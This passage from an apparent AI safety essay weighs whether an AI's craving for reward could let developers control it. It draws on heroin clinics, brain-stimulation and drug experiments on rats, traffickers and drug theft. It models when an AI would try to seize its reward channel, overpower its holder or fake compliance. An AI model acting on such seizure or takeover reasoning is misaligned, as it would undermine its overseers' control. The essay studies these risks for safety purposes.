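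Mallen thinks satiation could still work on a system with some ambition. Such a system would still care about losing its reward, so it would be more cautious than one driven by ambition alone. But to be confident in the plan, developers would need to show that nearly all of the system's unintended wants are easy to satisfy, which is harder than finding a few that are. Mallen considers the case strongest for early systems that can't yet take over but whose sloppy safety research could do harm later. Developers could also satiate only some copies of a system. However, they might too readily dismiss strange behaviour as the result of a harmless want they had already met.

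### Distrust and near-certain success

The threshold of 0.99t falls as the system trusts the developers less. Carlsmith thinks developers can usually deliver small, immediate rewards, because they control how they treat the system. He also expects a very capable system to be good at recognising a true promise. But safety researchers routinely deceive AI systems in tests. Carlsmith suggests reserving a channel for honest statements, as Mallen also recommends, and publishing commitments in records that are hard to fake. Mallen adds that a system might doubt the promise most when its developers are about to stop needing its cooperation.

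A system may also overestimate p. In the experiment with payments, the system is told the odds, but one that handles a stated 99% sensibly could still be overconfident about its own ability to break into a server.

Neither Mallen nor Forethought expects payment to restrain a system that is nearly certain it could rebel successfully. They hope earlier, weaker systems will accept payment to reveal their misalignment and help make later systems safe. One reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that this removes the warning people would get from a failed rebellion, and that the first attempt would then come when nobody could stop it. The reply was that a system which gave convincing evidence of its misalignment in return for payment would provide a similar warning without the damage. That is a fair reply if systems accept the offer, but if they stay silent, people get neither warning.

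### Patients who receive heroin from a clinic

Several countries already supply a drug to people who crave it and would otherwise go to great lengths to get it. In heroin-assisted treatment, patients inject pharmaceutical heroin at a clinic. It is for long-term users who have not been helped enough by methadone, a longer-acting opioid usually taken by mouth. Switzerland has offered it since the mid-1990s. *'This is hardcore'*, a study of patients in Middlesbrough, names Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark and Luxembourg among those that followed.

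In an early Swiss trial, published by Thomas Perneger and colleagues in 1998, 27 people in Geneva received heroin straight away, while 24 others waited six months and received other treatment in the meantime. At the end, one person in the heroin group and ten in the waiting group still used street heroin every day.

The British trial, RIOTT, enrolled 127 people who were still injecting street heroin on at least half of all days despite six months or more of oral treatment. *Supervised injectable heroin or injectable methadone versus optimised oral methadone* (2010) reports the main results after 26 weeks. Patients met the target if at least half of their weekly urine samples in the second half of the trial were free of street heroin.

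| Treatment | Patients | Still in treatment at 26 weeks | Met the target for street heroin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injectable heroin | 43 | 88% | 72% |
| Injectable methadone | 42 | 81% | 39% |
| Oral methadone | 42 | 69% | 27% |

Metrebian, Groshkova and colleagues (2015), in *Drug use, health and social outcomes of hard‐to‐treat heroin addicts*, found that crime, by contrast, fell steeply in all three groups, with no clear difference between them. Weekly spending on illegal drugs fell by about £289 in the heroin group and £163 in the oral methadone group. All the patients received a great deal of medical and social support, and the trial had no untreated group, so we can't tell how much of the fall in crime came from supplying an opioid.

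The reviews support the finding on street heroin. *Heroin on trial* (2015) covers six randomised trials and finds that patients who received supervised heroin reduced their street heroin use more than those who did not. Patients more often cut down than stopped. The EU drugs agency's summary of that review adds that the treatment's safety needs more attention. Cochrane's *Pharmaceutical heroin for heroin maintenance in chronic heroin dependents* covers eight trials with 2,007 patients and concludes more cautiously that the treatment may reduce illegal activity and possibly deaths. Bell, van der Waal and Strang, in *Supervised Injectable Heroin*, point out that short trials are a limited guide to treating a chronic condition.

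These trials are good evidence that people who crave a drug seek less of it elsewhere when a clinic supplies it. Injectable methadone worked much less well than heroin in RIOTT, which suggests that a close substitute may not be enough, although the trial wasn't designed to compare those two groups. The groups also did not differ in their use of crack, alcohol or benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives), so satisfying one craving did not affect the others.

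### Liquid handcuffs

A clinic that supplies a drug also gains power over its patients. Many people on methadone have to visit a clinic every day and swallow their dose in front of staff. The rule is meant to prevent overdoses and stop patients from selling the drug, but daily visits make it hard to keep a job, travel or look after children. Patients call this "liquid handcuffs". Their supply is steady, but they miss a dose if they miss a visit, so the clinic keeps much of the control that comes from a craving.

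Before the COVID-19 pandemic, American patients generally needed two years of treatment before they could take home a month's supply of methadone. In March 2020 the federal government let clinics give stable patients up to 28 days of doses, and less stable patients up to 14. Researchers at two federal health agencies later found that methadone's share of American overdose deaths fell from 4.5% in 2019 to 3.2% in 2021. A rise in deaths from illicit fentanyl would lower that share even if methadone had become no safer. But the number of deaths involving methadone held roughly steady after March 2020, so the looser rules did not produce the surge people had feared. The government made them permanent in 2024.

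### From patients to AI systems

The clinics offer some evidence that a reliable supply makes other ways of getting a reward less attractive. But a patient who buys street heroin is using a rival supplier, which is different from seizing the clinic's stock. The patients had almost no chance of taking over the clinic, and even one with 28 doses at home controlled only a small part of the supply. The trials therefore can't show what patients would have done if they'd had a good chance of taking over.

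The clinics also asked for little in return beyond attendance and good conduct. A developer wants an AI system to do difficult work, some of which nobody can check, and the trials don't show whether a satisfied agent would do it well.

The cravings also differ. A dose of heroin relieves withdrawal for some hours, and too much can kill, so there is a physical limit to how much a patient can use. An AI system's desire for a score has such a limit only if training produces one. Patients can also feel whether the clinic has given them the drug, but a system told that its score will be 1 whatever it does may have to trust its developers.

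## Animals and people steered by brain stimulation and drugs

Experimenters who control an animal's reward can demand much more of it than a heroin clinic asks of its patients, and can measure how hard the animal will work before it stops. They also usually control every way the animal can get the reward, so their experiments are a good guide to how craving affects the reward holder's control when the agent has almost no way to seize the reward.

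### Pressing for brain stimulation

James Olds discovered brain stimulation reward in a rat that he could steer by controlling the stimulation himself. A biographical memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024) describes how he put a rat in an open field, connected an electrode in its brain, and pressed a button to give it brief shocks. The rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last one. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, adds that Olds could move the rat's preferred spot by stimulating it in a different place.

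Olds and Milner (1954) reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* that stimulating a rat's brain could act as a reward. In later experiments, the rats mostly controlled the current themselves. In the box described in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958), a rat stepped on a pedal to get up to half a second of current. If the pedal did nothing, rats pressed it about 25 times in the first hour, mainly by accident, and five times an hour or less after that. If it delivered a reward, they pressed it at least 200 times in the first hour.

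How often rats pressed for stimulation depended on where the electrode was. They pressed about 200 times an hour when it was at the front of the forebrain, about 5,000 times when it was at the back of the hypothalamus, and up to 7,000 times when it was in one part of the midbrain. In an early experiment with 76 electrodes placed more or less at random, rats worked for stimulation at 36 points and avoided it at 11.

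The rats' fast pressing might have been a compulsion caused by the small box, so Olds also had hungry rats run a maze to reach the pedal. On the first day, their first run took more than 100 seconds on average. By the fourth day, the first run took 12 seconds, although they hadn't yet had any stimulation that day to prime them. In another experiment, rats got three stimulations at one lever and then had to cross an electrified grid to get three more at another. To get stimulation, well-fed rats endured far more painful foot shocks than rats that had gone 24 hours without food endured to get a meal.

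Some of these rats seemed insatiable. One with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. But a rat with an electrode in the septal area, further forward, pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had access for one hour a day, and only 1,000 times in total when it had access all day. How rewarding the stimulation was could also depend on hormones. At one site, a castrated rat worked for a weak current when it had been given testosterone, but ignored a current more than three times as strong when its hormone levels were low. Anyone relying on that reward to control the rat would have lost control when its hormone levels fell, even if the button still delivered the same current.

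### Starving within reach of food

The best-known evidence of how far this craving can go is *Effects of the Availability of Rewarding Septal and Hypothalamic Stimulation on Bar Pressing for Food* (Routtenberg and Lindy, 1965). Rats had one hour a day to press a lever for food. The experimenters then added a second lever, available during the same hour, that delivered brain stimulation. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they starved, while rats with septal electrodes kept eating.

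In Valenstein and Beer's *Continuous Opportunity for Reinforcing Brain Stimulation* (1964), rats could stimulate themselves at any time for weeks, with food and water always available. They pressed a great deal, but they also ate, drank, slept and kept up their weight. This makes it hard to accept as a general rule that a rat will choose stimulation over life, although people often retell the 1965 result as proof of it.

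The schedule explains much of the difference. A rat with only one hour at the levers loses eating time whenever it presses for stimulation, and if it puts off eating until it has had enough stimulation, it runs out of time. A rat with all day can do both. The starving rats did crave stimulation intensely, but the experimenters had also made it compete directly with food. A reward holder who wants craving to crowd out an agent's other motives can therefore achieve much of this by making access brief, though the agent may die as a result.

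### Rats guided by remote control

In all these experiments the rat decided when to press. Talwar, Xu and Hawley (2002), in *Rat navigation guided by remote control*, instead gave an operator control of the stimulation. Their team at the State University of New York used it to guide rats over terrain the operator chose. This is the closest animal case to a reward holder directing an agent through its craving.

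*Method and apparatus for guiding movement of a freely roaming animal* (Chapin, Talwar and colleagues, 2011), the team's patent, gives the fullest account. Each rat had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres whose stimulation is strongly rewarding, and in the two brain areas that receive signals from the left and right whiskers. A 28-gram backpack held a radio receiver, a small processor and a battery. An operator up to 500 metres away typed commands on a laptop, and each command sent a burst of about ten tiny pulses to one electrode.

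Training took ten sessions. The rats began in a figure-8 maze, where they earned bursts of reward by running forward. As a rat reached a turn, the operator stimulated one of the whisker areas in its brain, so that it felt a touch on one side of its face, and rewarded it for turning the correct way. According to the patent, a touch on the right felt like a barrier and made the rat turn left. Science News' *Rescue Rat*, which puts the number of rats at five, reported that they turned towards the touch instead. In either case, the rats had to learn through reward what the operator wanted.

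The rats kept obeying outside the maze. In open spaces they ran forward and turned on cue, at an average of 0.3 metres a second, throughout the one-hour tests. One rat climbed a ladder, crossed a narrow ledge, went down a flight of steps, passed through a hoop and descended a 70-degree ramp. Operators also steered rats through pipes, up trees and across piles of collapsed concrete, and sent them into brightly lit open arenas, which rats normally avoid. Harder obstacles required more stimulation, and the ramp required two rounds of rapid bursts.

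Innovations Report's *Remote-Controlled Rats* notes that even continuous stimulation could not make a rat jump from a dangerous height. Talwar said the rats were not zombies and worked with their instincts. Robin Murphy, who designs search-and-rescue robots, doubted the rats were suitable for real disasters. She asked how anyone would guide a rat that was out of sight, and whether the reward would hold its attention among distractions.

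The stimulation probably drove the rats forward directly, as well as rewarding them. Chapin and colleagues found that a burst of it got the rats moving and kept them going, so they used it as the command to go forward. A rat on the ramp may have been working for the next burst, or the last one may have driven it on. Stimulation given only after the rat reached the bottom might have been much less effective at getting it there.

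The rats had no realistic way to seize the reward channel, even though they carried part of it on their backs. No lever they could press controlled the stimulator. Commands came from a laptop that they couldn't reach and had no reason to connect with the reward. A rat might have damaged its backpack, but that would have ended the supply. To take control of the supply, it would have had to discover that radio signals triggered the bursts and then learn to send those signals itself. In the terms of the earlier model, the chance of success was practically zero, so a stronger craving could only make the rat more useful to the operator.

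### Control that fades, and control without reward

Later teams kept the basic method but changed the human operator's role. In *Automatic Training of Rat Cyborgs for Navigation* (2016), a computer trained the rats. In *Human Mind Control of Rat Cyborg's Continuous Locomotion with Wireless Brain-to-Brain Interface* (2019), people used their own brain signals to steer six rats, again with rewarding stimulation as the command to move forward.

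Obedience taught this way has to be maintained. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *A Novel Method for the Locomotion Control of a Rat Robot* that rats take one to two weeks to learn the steering cues and need retraining every few days. A well-trained rat that has not navigated for more than a week has to get used to the stimulation again before it can manage difficult ground. A badly timed burst of rewarding stimulation can also teach the wrong behaviour. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list in *Construction, Control, and Application of Cyborg Animal* a success rate of about 87.5% for one reward-steered system, but only 65% in a field of obstacles. They add that the same animal may respond differently from one experiment to the next.

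Because of these problems, engineers have moved away from using reward. Li and colleagues stimulated a pathway involved in movement, which made rats turn at once and without training. A current of 40 microamperes turned them by about 34 degrees, and 90 microamperes by about 232 degrees. To make the rats go up and down slopes, the researchers stimulated the region where the brain's reward system begins. They suspect that this worked partly through motivation and partly by acting directly on movement. The rats stopped as soon as the stimulation ended.

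The pigeons now flying over Russia probably belong with these newer methods. Meduza's *Russian neurotechnology company says it can steer pigeon flocks* (2025) reports that the company Neiry implants electrodes that prompt a bird to turn left or right. Neiry claims that the bird itself "wants" to go that way and that any animal can be controlled after the operation, without training. *Russian firm deploys brain-implanted pigeons as remote-controlled biodrones with cameras* (Morales, 2026) reports that by late November 2026 the company was offering the birds for aerial photography. If the birds really need no training, they are not learning to earn anything, and an impulse to turn gives them nothing to bargain over, so their obedience is poor evidence about control through reward.

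A holder may soon be able to deliver drugs into a brain from another continent. *A Brain Implant in Korea Was Just Controlled From The US* (Öz, 2026) describes an implant in South Korea that researchers operated from Chicago with a delay of about a tenth of a second. In separate tests on rats, the implant delivered cocaine to a brain region involved in reward, and the dose changed how much the rats moved. The cocaine did not depend on what the rats did. In another test, rats received injected cocaine while light from the implant activated a signalling pathway in their brains. Unlike other rats, they did not come to prefer the compartment where they had received the drug. The same device might therefore let a holder both supply a reward and weaken the attachment to it.

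### The price of a dose

Experiments with guided rats show that controlling an animal's reward can make it work, but not how much work it will do. Self-administration experiments measure this with progressive-ratio schedules, in which each reward requires more presses than the last until the animal reaches its breakpoint, where it gives up. William Hodos introduced these schedules in 1961 with rats that worked for sweetened milk. On a schedule that Richardson and Roberts describe in *Progressive Ratio Schedules in Drug Self-Administration Studies in Rats* (1996), the first dose of a drug requires one press, the tenth 32, the fifteenth 95 and the twentieth 268.

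But a holder usually cares less about the breakpoint than about the total amount of work. For that, researchers plot a demand curve, which shows how much of the reward an animal takes at each price. Hursh and Silberberg proposed a widely used equation for it in *Economic Demand and Essential Value* (2008):

log Q = log Q₀ + k(e^(−αQ₀C) − 1).

Here Q is the number of doses the animal takes when each dose requires C presses, Q₀ is the number it would take if doses required no presses, and the logarithms are to base 10. The constant k sets how far consumption can fall in total. The important quantity is α, which measures how quickly consumption falls as C rises, so an animal with a low α keeps working for doses even when each one requires many presses.

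Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rats would each take 100 free doses a day and that k is 2. The first rat has an α of 0.0001, and the second, which craves the drug more, has an α of 0.00005. If each dose takes 10 presses, αQ₀C is 0.1 for the first rat. The logarithm of its daily consumption is then 2 + 2(0.905 − 1), or about 1.81, so it takes about 65 doses a day and presses about 645 times.

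| Presses per dose | First rat: doses | First rat: total presses | Second rat: doses | Second rat: total presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 96 | 98 | 98 |
| 10 | 65 | 645 | 80 | 799 |
| 29 | 31 | 910 | 54 | 1,558 |
| 58 | 13 | 764 | 31 | 1,820 |
| 100 | 5 | 544 | 16 | 1,633 |

When each dose takes few presses, the two rats are almost indistinguishable. The difference in craving appears only as the number of presses per dose rises. Halving α doubles the most work a holder can get, from about 910 presses a day to about 1,820, but even the second rat works less once a dose takes more than 58 presses. A holder who raises the requirement too far gets less work and leaves the agent without most of what it wants, which would be risky if the agent had any way to seize the supply.

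The equation describes simple, repeated work that is rewarded immediately. It fits many experiments with animals and drugs, but a value of α measured in rats is not an estimate of how hard an AI system would work for its score.

### Unlimited cocaine and heroin

When a drug is always available and takes little effort to get, its effects depend a great deal on which drug it is. Bozarth and Wise (1985), in *Toxicity Associated With Long-term Intravenous Heroin and Cocaine Self-administration in the Rat*, let rats inject themselves around the clock for 30 days. The rats on heroin slowly increased their intake over the first two weeks but kept grooming and largely held their weight. The rats on cocaine took it in erratic bouts, stopped grooming and lost up to 47% of their body weight. By the end of the 30 days, 90% of the cocaine rats had died, compared with 36% of the heroin rats.

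These deaths resemble the starvation in Routtenberg and Lindy's experiment, but these rats had all day, so limited time cannot explain them. Cocaine suppresses appetite and sleep and is poisonous in large amounts, so the deaths don't measure craving alone. The rats also had little else to do in their cages, and the next section covers animals that had a better alternative. Still, the cocaine rats are a reason not to assume that an agent with free access to its reward will settle down, even though Valenstein and Beer's rats did and the heroin rats mostly did.

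An agent killed by its reward can no longer work for the reward holder, even if it never tried to take over. The experimenters could have kept the cocaine rats alive by rationing the drug, which would also have given them more power over the rats.

### Heath's patients

The psychiatrist Robert Heath began implanting electrodes in patients' brains at Tulane University in 1950, and later let some of them stimulate themselves. In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), he describes two men who each wore a set of buttons on his belt, with each button connected to a different part of the brain. One man had narcolepsy, which made him fall asleep abruptly. To stay awake, he pressed a button that stimulated his septal area. When he fell asleep too quickly to reach it, friends pressed it for him.

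The other man, who had epilepsy, pressed one button most often, although it didn't give him the most pleasure. He said it made him feel as if he were about to recall a memory, but he could never quite grasp it. The feeling frustrated him, and he kept trying. How often he pressed the button was a poor guide to how much he enjoyed it, as with the cocaine users who pressed for a dose they could not feel.

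A third patient, known as B-19, appears in a 1972 paper by Moan and Heath. He was a young gay man, and the researchers used brain stimulation to try to make him heterosexual. When they let him press the button himself, he pressed it as many as 1,500 times in a three-hour session. He protested when they disconnected him, but he didn't get the button back. Although he could press it as often as he liked during a session, the researchers decided when each session began and ended, so he never controlled access to the stimulation.

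The ethical faults of this work are severe. Heath put electrodes deep in the brains of people with serious mental illness, many of whom were in no position to refuse. The procedure carried considerable risk and was unlikely to help them. In B-19's case, he and Moan treated homosexuality as a disease and hired a prostitute to test whether they had cured him. These faults also weaken the evidence. The patients were few and ill, they depended on the doctor who was asking how they felt, and he had no comparison group. The reports make it credible that brain stimulation can strongly attract a person, but Heath never tested whether he could make anyone obey him by withholding it. A later patient, who took her stimulator home, managed to alter the device.

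### Traffickers who control the supply

Some human traffickers use drug addiction to control their victims. Some look for people who are already addicted, and others introduce their victims to a drug. They then supply the drug in return for sex work or labour and withhold it as a punishment. In a federal case in Florida that ended in a conviction in 2013, prosecutors described a man who gave women opioids, told them they owed him for the pills, and held back further doses so that withdrawal would make them sick until they worked.

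Lederer and Wetzel (2014), in *The Health Consequences of Sex Trafficking*, surveyed about 100 survivors in the United States. About 84% had used alcohol or drugs while a trafficker controlled them, and 28% said they had been forced to. Many victims may have used drugs to cope rather than because they were forced. The survey included only survivors the researchers could reach, so it doesn't measure how common forced use is among all victims.

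The accounts also can't isolate the effect of the drug, because traffickers beat and threaten people, take their documents, invent debts and cut them off from their families. Someone who obeys may be avoiding violence as much as withdrawal, and withdrawal is itself a punishment that the supplier can time. But the accounts show that people will act against their own interests, sometimes for years, partly because another person controls a drug they need.

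Trafficking cases are more relevant to capable agents than the rat experiments because a victim usually knows who has the drug and may know where it is kept, whereas a guided rat had no idea where its reward came from. The trafficker can still keep control by making it too dangerous to take the drug or leave. So craving can give a holder power over an agent that fully understands the reward channel, provided the channel is well enough guarded. But the trafficker is a person of roughly the same abilities as the victim, with accomplices and weapons. An AI system might come to outmatch its holder, which would remove the protection these traffickers rely on.

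### Obedience short of seizure

When an agent has no chance of seizing the reward, the earlier model predicts that it will cooperate at any level of craving. But the model leaves out the option of doing nothing, which the rat that refused to jump chose. An agent obeys the holder only when it wants the reward more than it wants to avoid the effort, pain or danger of the task. Stronger craving makes it willing to endure more, and Olds's rats on the electrified grid show how much more. But the demand curve and the rat that refused to jump both show that there is still a limit.

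Within that limit, a holder whose agent can't reach the reward channel has a lot of control, at least over tasks that the holder can watch and reward immediately. The operators of the guided rats could see each turn, so a rat couldn't fake a correct one, and they gave the reward within seconds. None of these experiments tested a reward that came a year after the work, as in Byrnes's $1 billion example, or work too complicated for the holder to judge.

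## What craving animals and people do when the reward is blocked or rivalled

The rats in those experiments only had to press, run or turn to earn their reward. Someone addicted to a street drug has to find the money, locate a seller and agree a price, often in new circumstances each day. If craving makes an agent good at solving such problems, it might also help the agent get around the safeguards on a reward channel. Craving might instead make an agent reckless, or the agent might easily be persuaded to accept other rewards instead.

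### A new puzzle every day

In *Are cocaine-seeking "habits" necessary for the development of addiction-like behavior in rats?* (2017), Singer, Fadanelli and colleagues made 34 rats solve a different puzzle each day for 20 days. The puzzles involved a wheel, a lever and a hole the rats could poke with their noses. In one puzzle, a rat had to press the lever four times and then turn the wheel twice, and a fifth press sent it back to the start. Solving the puzzle gave the rat five minutes with a second lever, which delivered cocaine. After a 25-minute break it could try again, up to ten times a day.

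The rats improved at each puzzle during the day, but even late in a session they solved it only about 45% of the time. The previous day's solution was useless, so they couldn't rely on a fixed routine. They still worked faster as the weeks passed and the puzzles became harder.

Some of the rats also developed signs of addiction. Of the 15 that completed every test, five scored in the top third on at least two of three measures: how hard they would work for cocaine, how much shock they would endure for it, and how long they kept pressing after it stopped coming. Before the puzzles, these five had not differed from the others on the work or shock measures. The researchers picked them by their later scores, so chance could explain some of the change. But the five also sped up more at solving the puzzles than the others did, and speed was not one of the selection measures. The rats as a group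 became willing to work harder for cocaine, yet took no more of it when getting it required almost no work. Craving can evidently grow with use while the amount that satisfies the animal stays the same.

The experiment is good evidence that intense drug-seeking can be flexible, but weaker evidence of ingenuity. Every rat had a lot of training with food rewards first, and a rat that hadn't solved a puzzle after 10 or 15 minutes got access to cocaine with its next response. When the researchers removed the tones that marked each completed step, the rats tried no harder than they did during the breaks and never reached the cocaine lever.

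Singer and colleagues didn't test whether rats that solved puzzles for cocaine would keep seeking it once they no longer wanted it. Rats that solved similar puzzles for food slowed down after eating their fill. *Punishment resistance for cocaine is associated with inflexible habits in rats* used this kind of test with cocaine and linked persistence under shock to habits that the rats could not override. Flexible and habitual seeking probably both exist, and a reward holder has more to fear from the flexible kind.

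### Carrying on despite shocks

Threats can also control an agent, but long drug use can make them less effective. In *Evidence for addiction-like behavior in the rat*, Deroche-Gamonet, Belin and Piazza (2004) gave rats access to cocaine for about three months, while most such experiments lasted 10 to 30 days, according to CBS News. They tested how hard the rats would work for cocaine, whether they kept trying when a signal showed that none was available, and whether they kept taking it when each dose came with a shock. Oxford University Press' *Animal models of compulsive cocaine use* reports that the rats most prone to relapse became steadily more addiction-like on all three tests, while those least prone did not.

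The review *Neural and psychological mechanisms underlying compulsive drug seeking habits and drug memories* reports that after 100 days of cocaine, but not after 40, a minority of rats (20%) kept responding despite shocks. In another procedure, half of the rats' attempts to reach cocaine unpredictably ended in a shock instead, and all the rats with only a brief history of the drug stopped trying.

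Louk Vanderschuren and Barry Everitt published a related experiment in the same issue of *Science* in 2004. They taught rats to fear a tone by pairing it with shocks, then played the tone while the rats were seeking cocaine. The tone stopped rats with little experience of the drug, but rats with long experience carried on. It also stopped rats with long experience of working for sugar, so practice alone doesn't explain why the experienced cocaine rats carried on.

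Vincent Pascoli, Christian Lüscher and their colleagues in Geneva used no drug. They altered mice so that light from an implanted fibre activated their dopamine neurons, and let the mice switch on the light themselves. Some of the mice accepted shocks to keep doing so, and others gave up. *Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients forecast individual preference for drug versus natural rewards* used the same kind of test, and about half the mice persisted. In *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum*, where a similar shock came with every third dose of cocaine, 8 of 35 mice (23%) persisted. Direct stimulation may therefore lead more animals to persist despite shocks than a drug does, although the two experiments differed in other ways.

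The share that persists also depends on how researchers classify the animals. *Neurobehavioral Precursors of Compulsive Cocaine Seeking in Dual Frontostriatal Circuits* sorted rats by computer according to their behaviour under shock, and classed 18% as highly compulsive, 41% as intermediate and 41% as low. Other studies count the rats that score above a chosen percentile on several tests, which partly fixes the answer in advance. In *Fluorodeoxyglucose-Positron Emission Tomography in Rats with Prolonged Cocaine Self-Administration*, 8 of 43 rats scored in the top 40% on all three of Deroche-Gamonet's tests. Only about three would have done so if the tests were unrelated, so the traits do tend to occur together. The researchers compared those eight rats with eight of the 15 that scored low on every test. The two groups had taken about the same total amount of cocaine, so exposure can't explain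 the difference between them.

Researchers disagree about whether some animals persist despite punishment because they value the drug more or because they are less sensitive to punishment. *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect* counts 11 studies in which persistence correlated with how much the animal valued the drug, and four in which it didn't. In *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, mice that later persisted despite shocks had reached about the same breakpoint (the most work they would do for stimulation) as mice that later gave up.

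In the earlier model, either a stronger craving or a weaker fear of punishment can lead an agent to seize the reward, but the two call for different responses. If the agent values the reward highly, the holder could offer it more for obeying. An agent that merely ignores punishment might also respond to a larger reward, but harsher threats would not deter it.

Variation between individuals is also a problem for anyone in charge of many agents. If each of ten rats has a 20% chance of defying shocks, the chance that at least one will is about 89%. Copies of a single AI system might be much more alike than rats are, in which case nearly all or almost none would defy a threat.

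### Better offers

An animal that endures shocks for cocaine might still choose another reward over it. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) gave rats eight choices a day between a lever that delivered a dose of cocaine and one that gave them 20 seconds to drink saccharin-sweetened water. Each day, the rats tried each lever twice before choosing, so they knew what it delivered. 94% of the rats preferred the sweet water.

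The researchers tried to reverse this preference. They raised the cocaine dose sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions, and delayed the sweet water by up to 18 seconds. They also required eight presses for either reward instead of two, which made the rats choose sweet water even more often. Eleven rats had previously had cocaine for six hours a day over three weeks and more than tripled their daily intake, but they also came to prefer the sweet water. Rats did prefer cocaine to plain water.

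Rats that prefer sweet water to cocaine can eventually switch if the water takes more work to get. In *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, researchers required up to 16 times as many presses for sweet water as for cocaine to find the point at which each rat switched. Rats also differ in which rewards they prefer. In *The Development of a Preference for Cocaine over Food*, Perry, Westenbroek and Becker (2013) separated rats that preferred cocaine to tasty food pellets from those that preferred the pellets, to identify the ones most vulnerable to addiction.

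A rat that prefers sweetness also won't necessarily endure more punishment for it. In *Differential vulnerability to the punishment of cocaine related behaviours*, shocks reduced rats' work for sugar much more than their work for cocaine. These were different rats under different conditions, but the result is a reason not to rank cravings by a single test. An agent might readily accept an alternative reward but still be very hard to deter when none is available.

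The company of other rats can also compete with drugs. In 2018 Marco Venniro, Yavin Shaham and their colleagues let rats choose between a drug and time with another rat. They first housed the rats in pairs and trained one of each pair to press a lever for access to its partner (*The impact of social variables in preclinical models of cocaine abuse*). In later work by Venniro, summarised in *What does a dollar mean to you?*, every rat chose company over cocaine every time, unless the researchers delayed the company considerably or punished the rats for choosing it. According to the review *Dopamine Circuit Mechanisms of Addiction-Like Behaviors*, company that rats find rewarding can protect even those that have taken a lot of drugs.

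Rat Park is the most famous experiment on this subject, but it is also one of the less secure. In the late 1970s, Bruce Alexander and his colleagues in Canada kept some rats alone in small cages and others in a large, mixed-sex colony with plenty to do. The colony rats drank much less morphine solution. Attempts to reproduce this had mixed results. Petrie failed to do so in 1996 and suggested that his rats might have differed genetically from Alexander's. Rat Park also changed company, space and activity together, so we can't tell which of them mattered. The choice experiments are better evidence because they offer the same animal two known rewards.

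Withdrawal can also change which reward an animal chooses. The review *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models* concludes that the vast majority of animals turn away from drugs when they have a broader choice, but it also mentions early work by Spragg, who offered dependent chimpanzees morphine or food. They chose the syringe when they were due a dose and the food soon after they'd had one. An alternative reward may therefore fail to draw an animal away from a drug when its craving is strongest.

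Carl Hart, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, gave people who regularly smoked crack cocaine a similar choice. They stayed on a hospital ward, tried a dose, and then chose several times between another dose of the same size and $5. They usually took the larger doses but often gave up the smaller ones for the money. Hart told *The New York Times* in 2013 that when he raised the offer to $20, every crack and methamphetamine user took the money, even though they wouldn't get it until the experiment ended weeks later.

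These choices suggest that people can turn down a drug they crave. But the studies were small, and the participants had agreed to live on a ward where they could not go out and buy more. Money can also buy cocaine later, so someone who takes $20 may be postponing the drug instead of giving it up.

All this makes a craving seem less powerful than it does in a bare chamber, where the drug is often the only interesting thing available. Byrnes's plan to switch off his system's rival drives, such as curiosity, would put the system in much the same position as the rat in that chamber, and whoever holds the reward would gain control because the system would want nothing else.

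Alternatives can also reduce the risk of seizure, but they can increase it if the agent would still have them after a failed attempt. In the earlier model, where cooperation brings 1 per step and a successful seizure brings 10, an agent with no other motives should try once its chance of success exceeds 0.1. Suppose it also enjoys something else worth 5 per step, such as company, and would lose that as well if it failed. Cooperation is now worth 6 and success 15, so the threshold rises to 0.4. Now suppose the agent instead has a fallback worth 0.5 per step, which is available only after it leaves the holder and which nobody can take away. The agent then loses less by failing, and the threshold falls to about 0.05.

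### Tampering, theft and ransom

One patient frequently tampered with the device that supplied her reward, trying to make it stronger. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, 1986), quoted at length in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Doctors had implanted it to treat chronic pain, and she discovered that it also produced erotic sensations. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a chronic sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She carried on even though the strongest setting had disturbed her heart rhythm.

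The patient already had the stimulator at home, so the main limit left to her doctors was its maximum strength, which she tried to overcome. But she also begged her family to limit her access, then demanded the device back after a short break. Part of her wanted somebody else to hold the reward, presumably because she cared about other things, such as her health and her family. An agent that wanted only its reward would have no reason to give up control of it. The report is a detailed medical record, but it covers a single patient, so it doesn't show how common such tampering is.

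Mind Hacks also mentions a 2005 case report of a man with Parkinson's disease who found that switching his stimulator on and off gave him a feeling like morphine. He exploited the device's ordinary controls, which is closer to reward hacking than to tampering.

A story about macaques is less reliable because nobody published the experiment. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* repeats a private account in which monkeys refused to let go of a control that delivered rewarding brain stimulation. The experimenter wasn't strong enough to pull it away and had to wait for the monkey to give up. Eventually a mechanic at the air-force base set up a motor from an aeroplane's landing gear to pull it away. The monkeys were keeping hold of something the experimenter had given them, not breaking into a supply.

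People who steal drugs at work are much clearer cases of seizing the reward. David Kwiatkowski, a hospital technician in the United States, took syringes of the opioid fentanyl meant for patients, injected himself, and put back syringes filled with salt water, which hid the theft from the people who were supposed to control the drug. He had hepatitis C and infected dozens of patients. Staff at earlier hospitals had caught or suspected him, but he had found work elsewhere. In 2013 a federal court sentenced him to 39 years in prison.

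His case shows that a person who craves a drug and has access to it may take great risks with his own freedom and other people's lives, but one case can't show how many would. Anaesthetists, who handle strong opioids every day, make up an unusually large share of the doctors treated for addiction. Easy access may be one reason, but the job might also attract people already at risk. Investigators can count only the thefts they discover, so the record leaves out the most skilful thieves.

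Animals don't always need a craving to seize things. At the Uluwatu Temple in Bali, long-tailed macaques steal visitors' belongings and return them for food. For *Acquisition of object-robbing and object/food-bartering behaviours* (2021), Leca, Gunst and colleagues filmed thousands of attempts over about a year. Temple staff feed these monkeys fruit and vegetables every day, so hunger is probably not the main cause.

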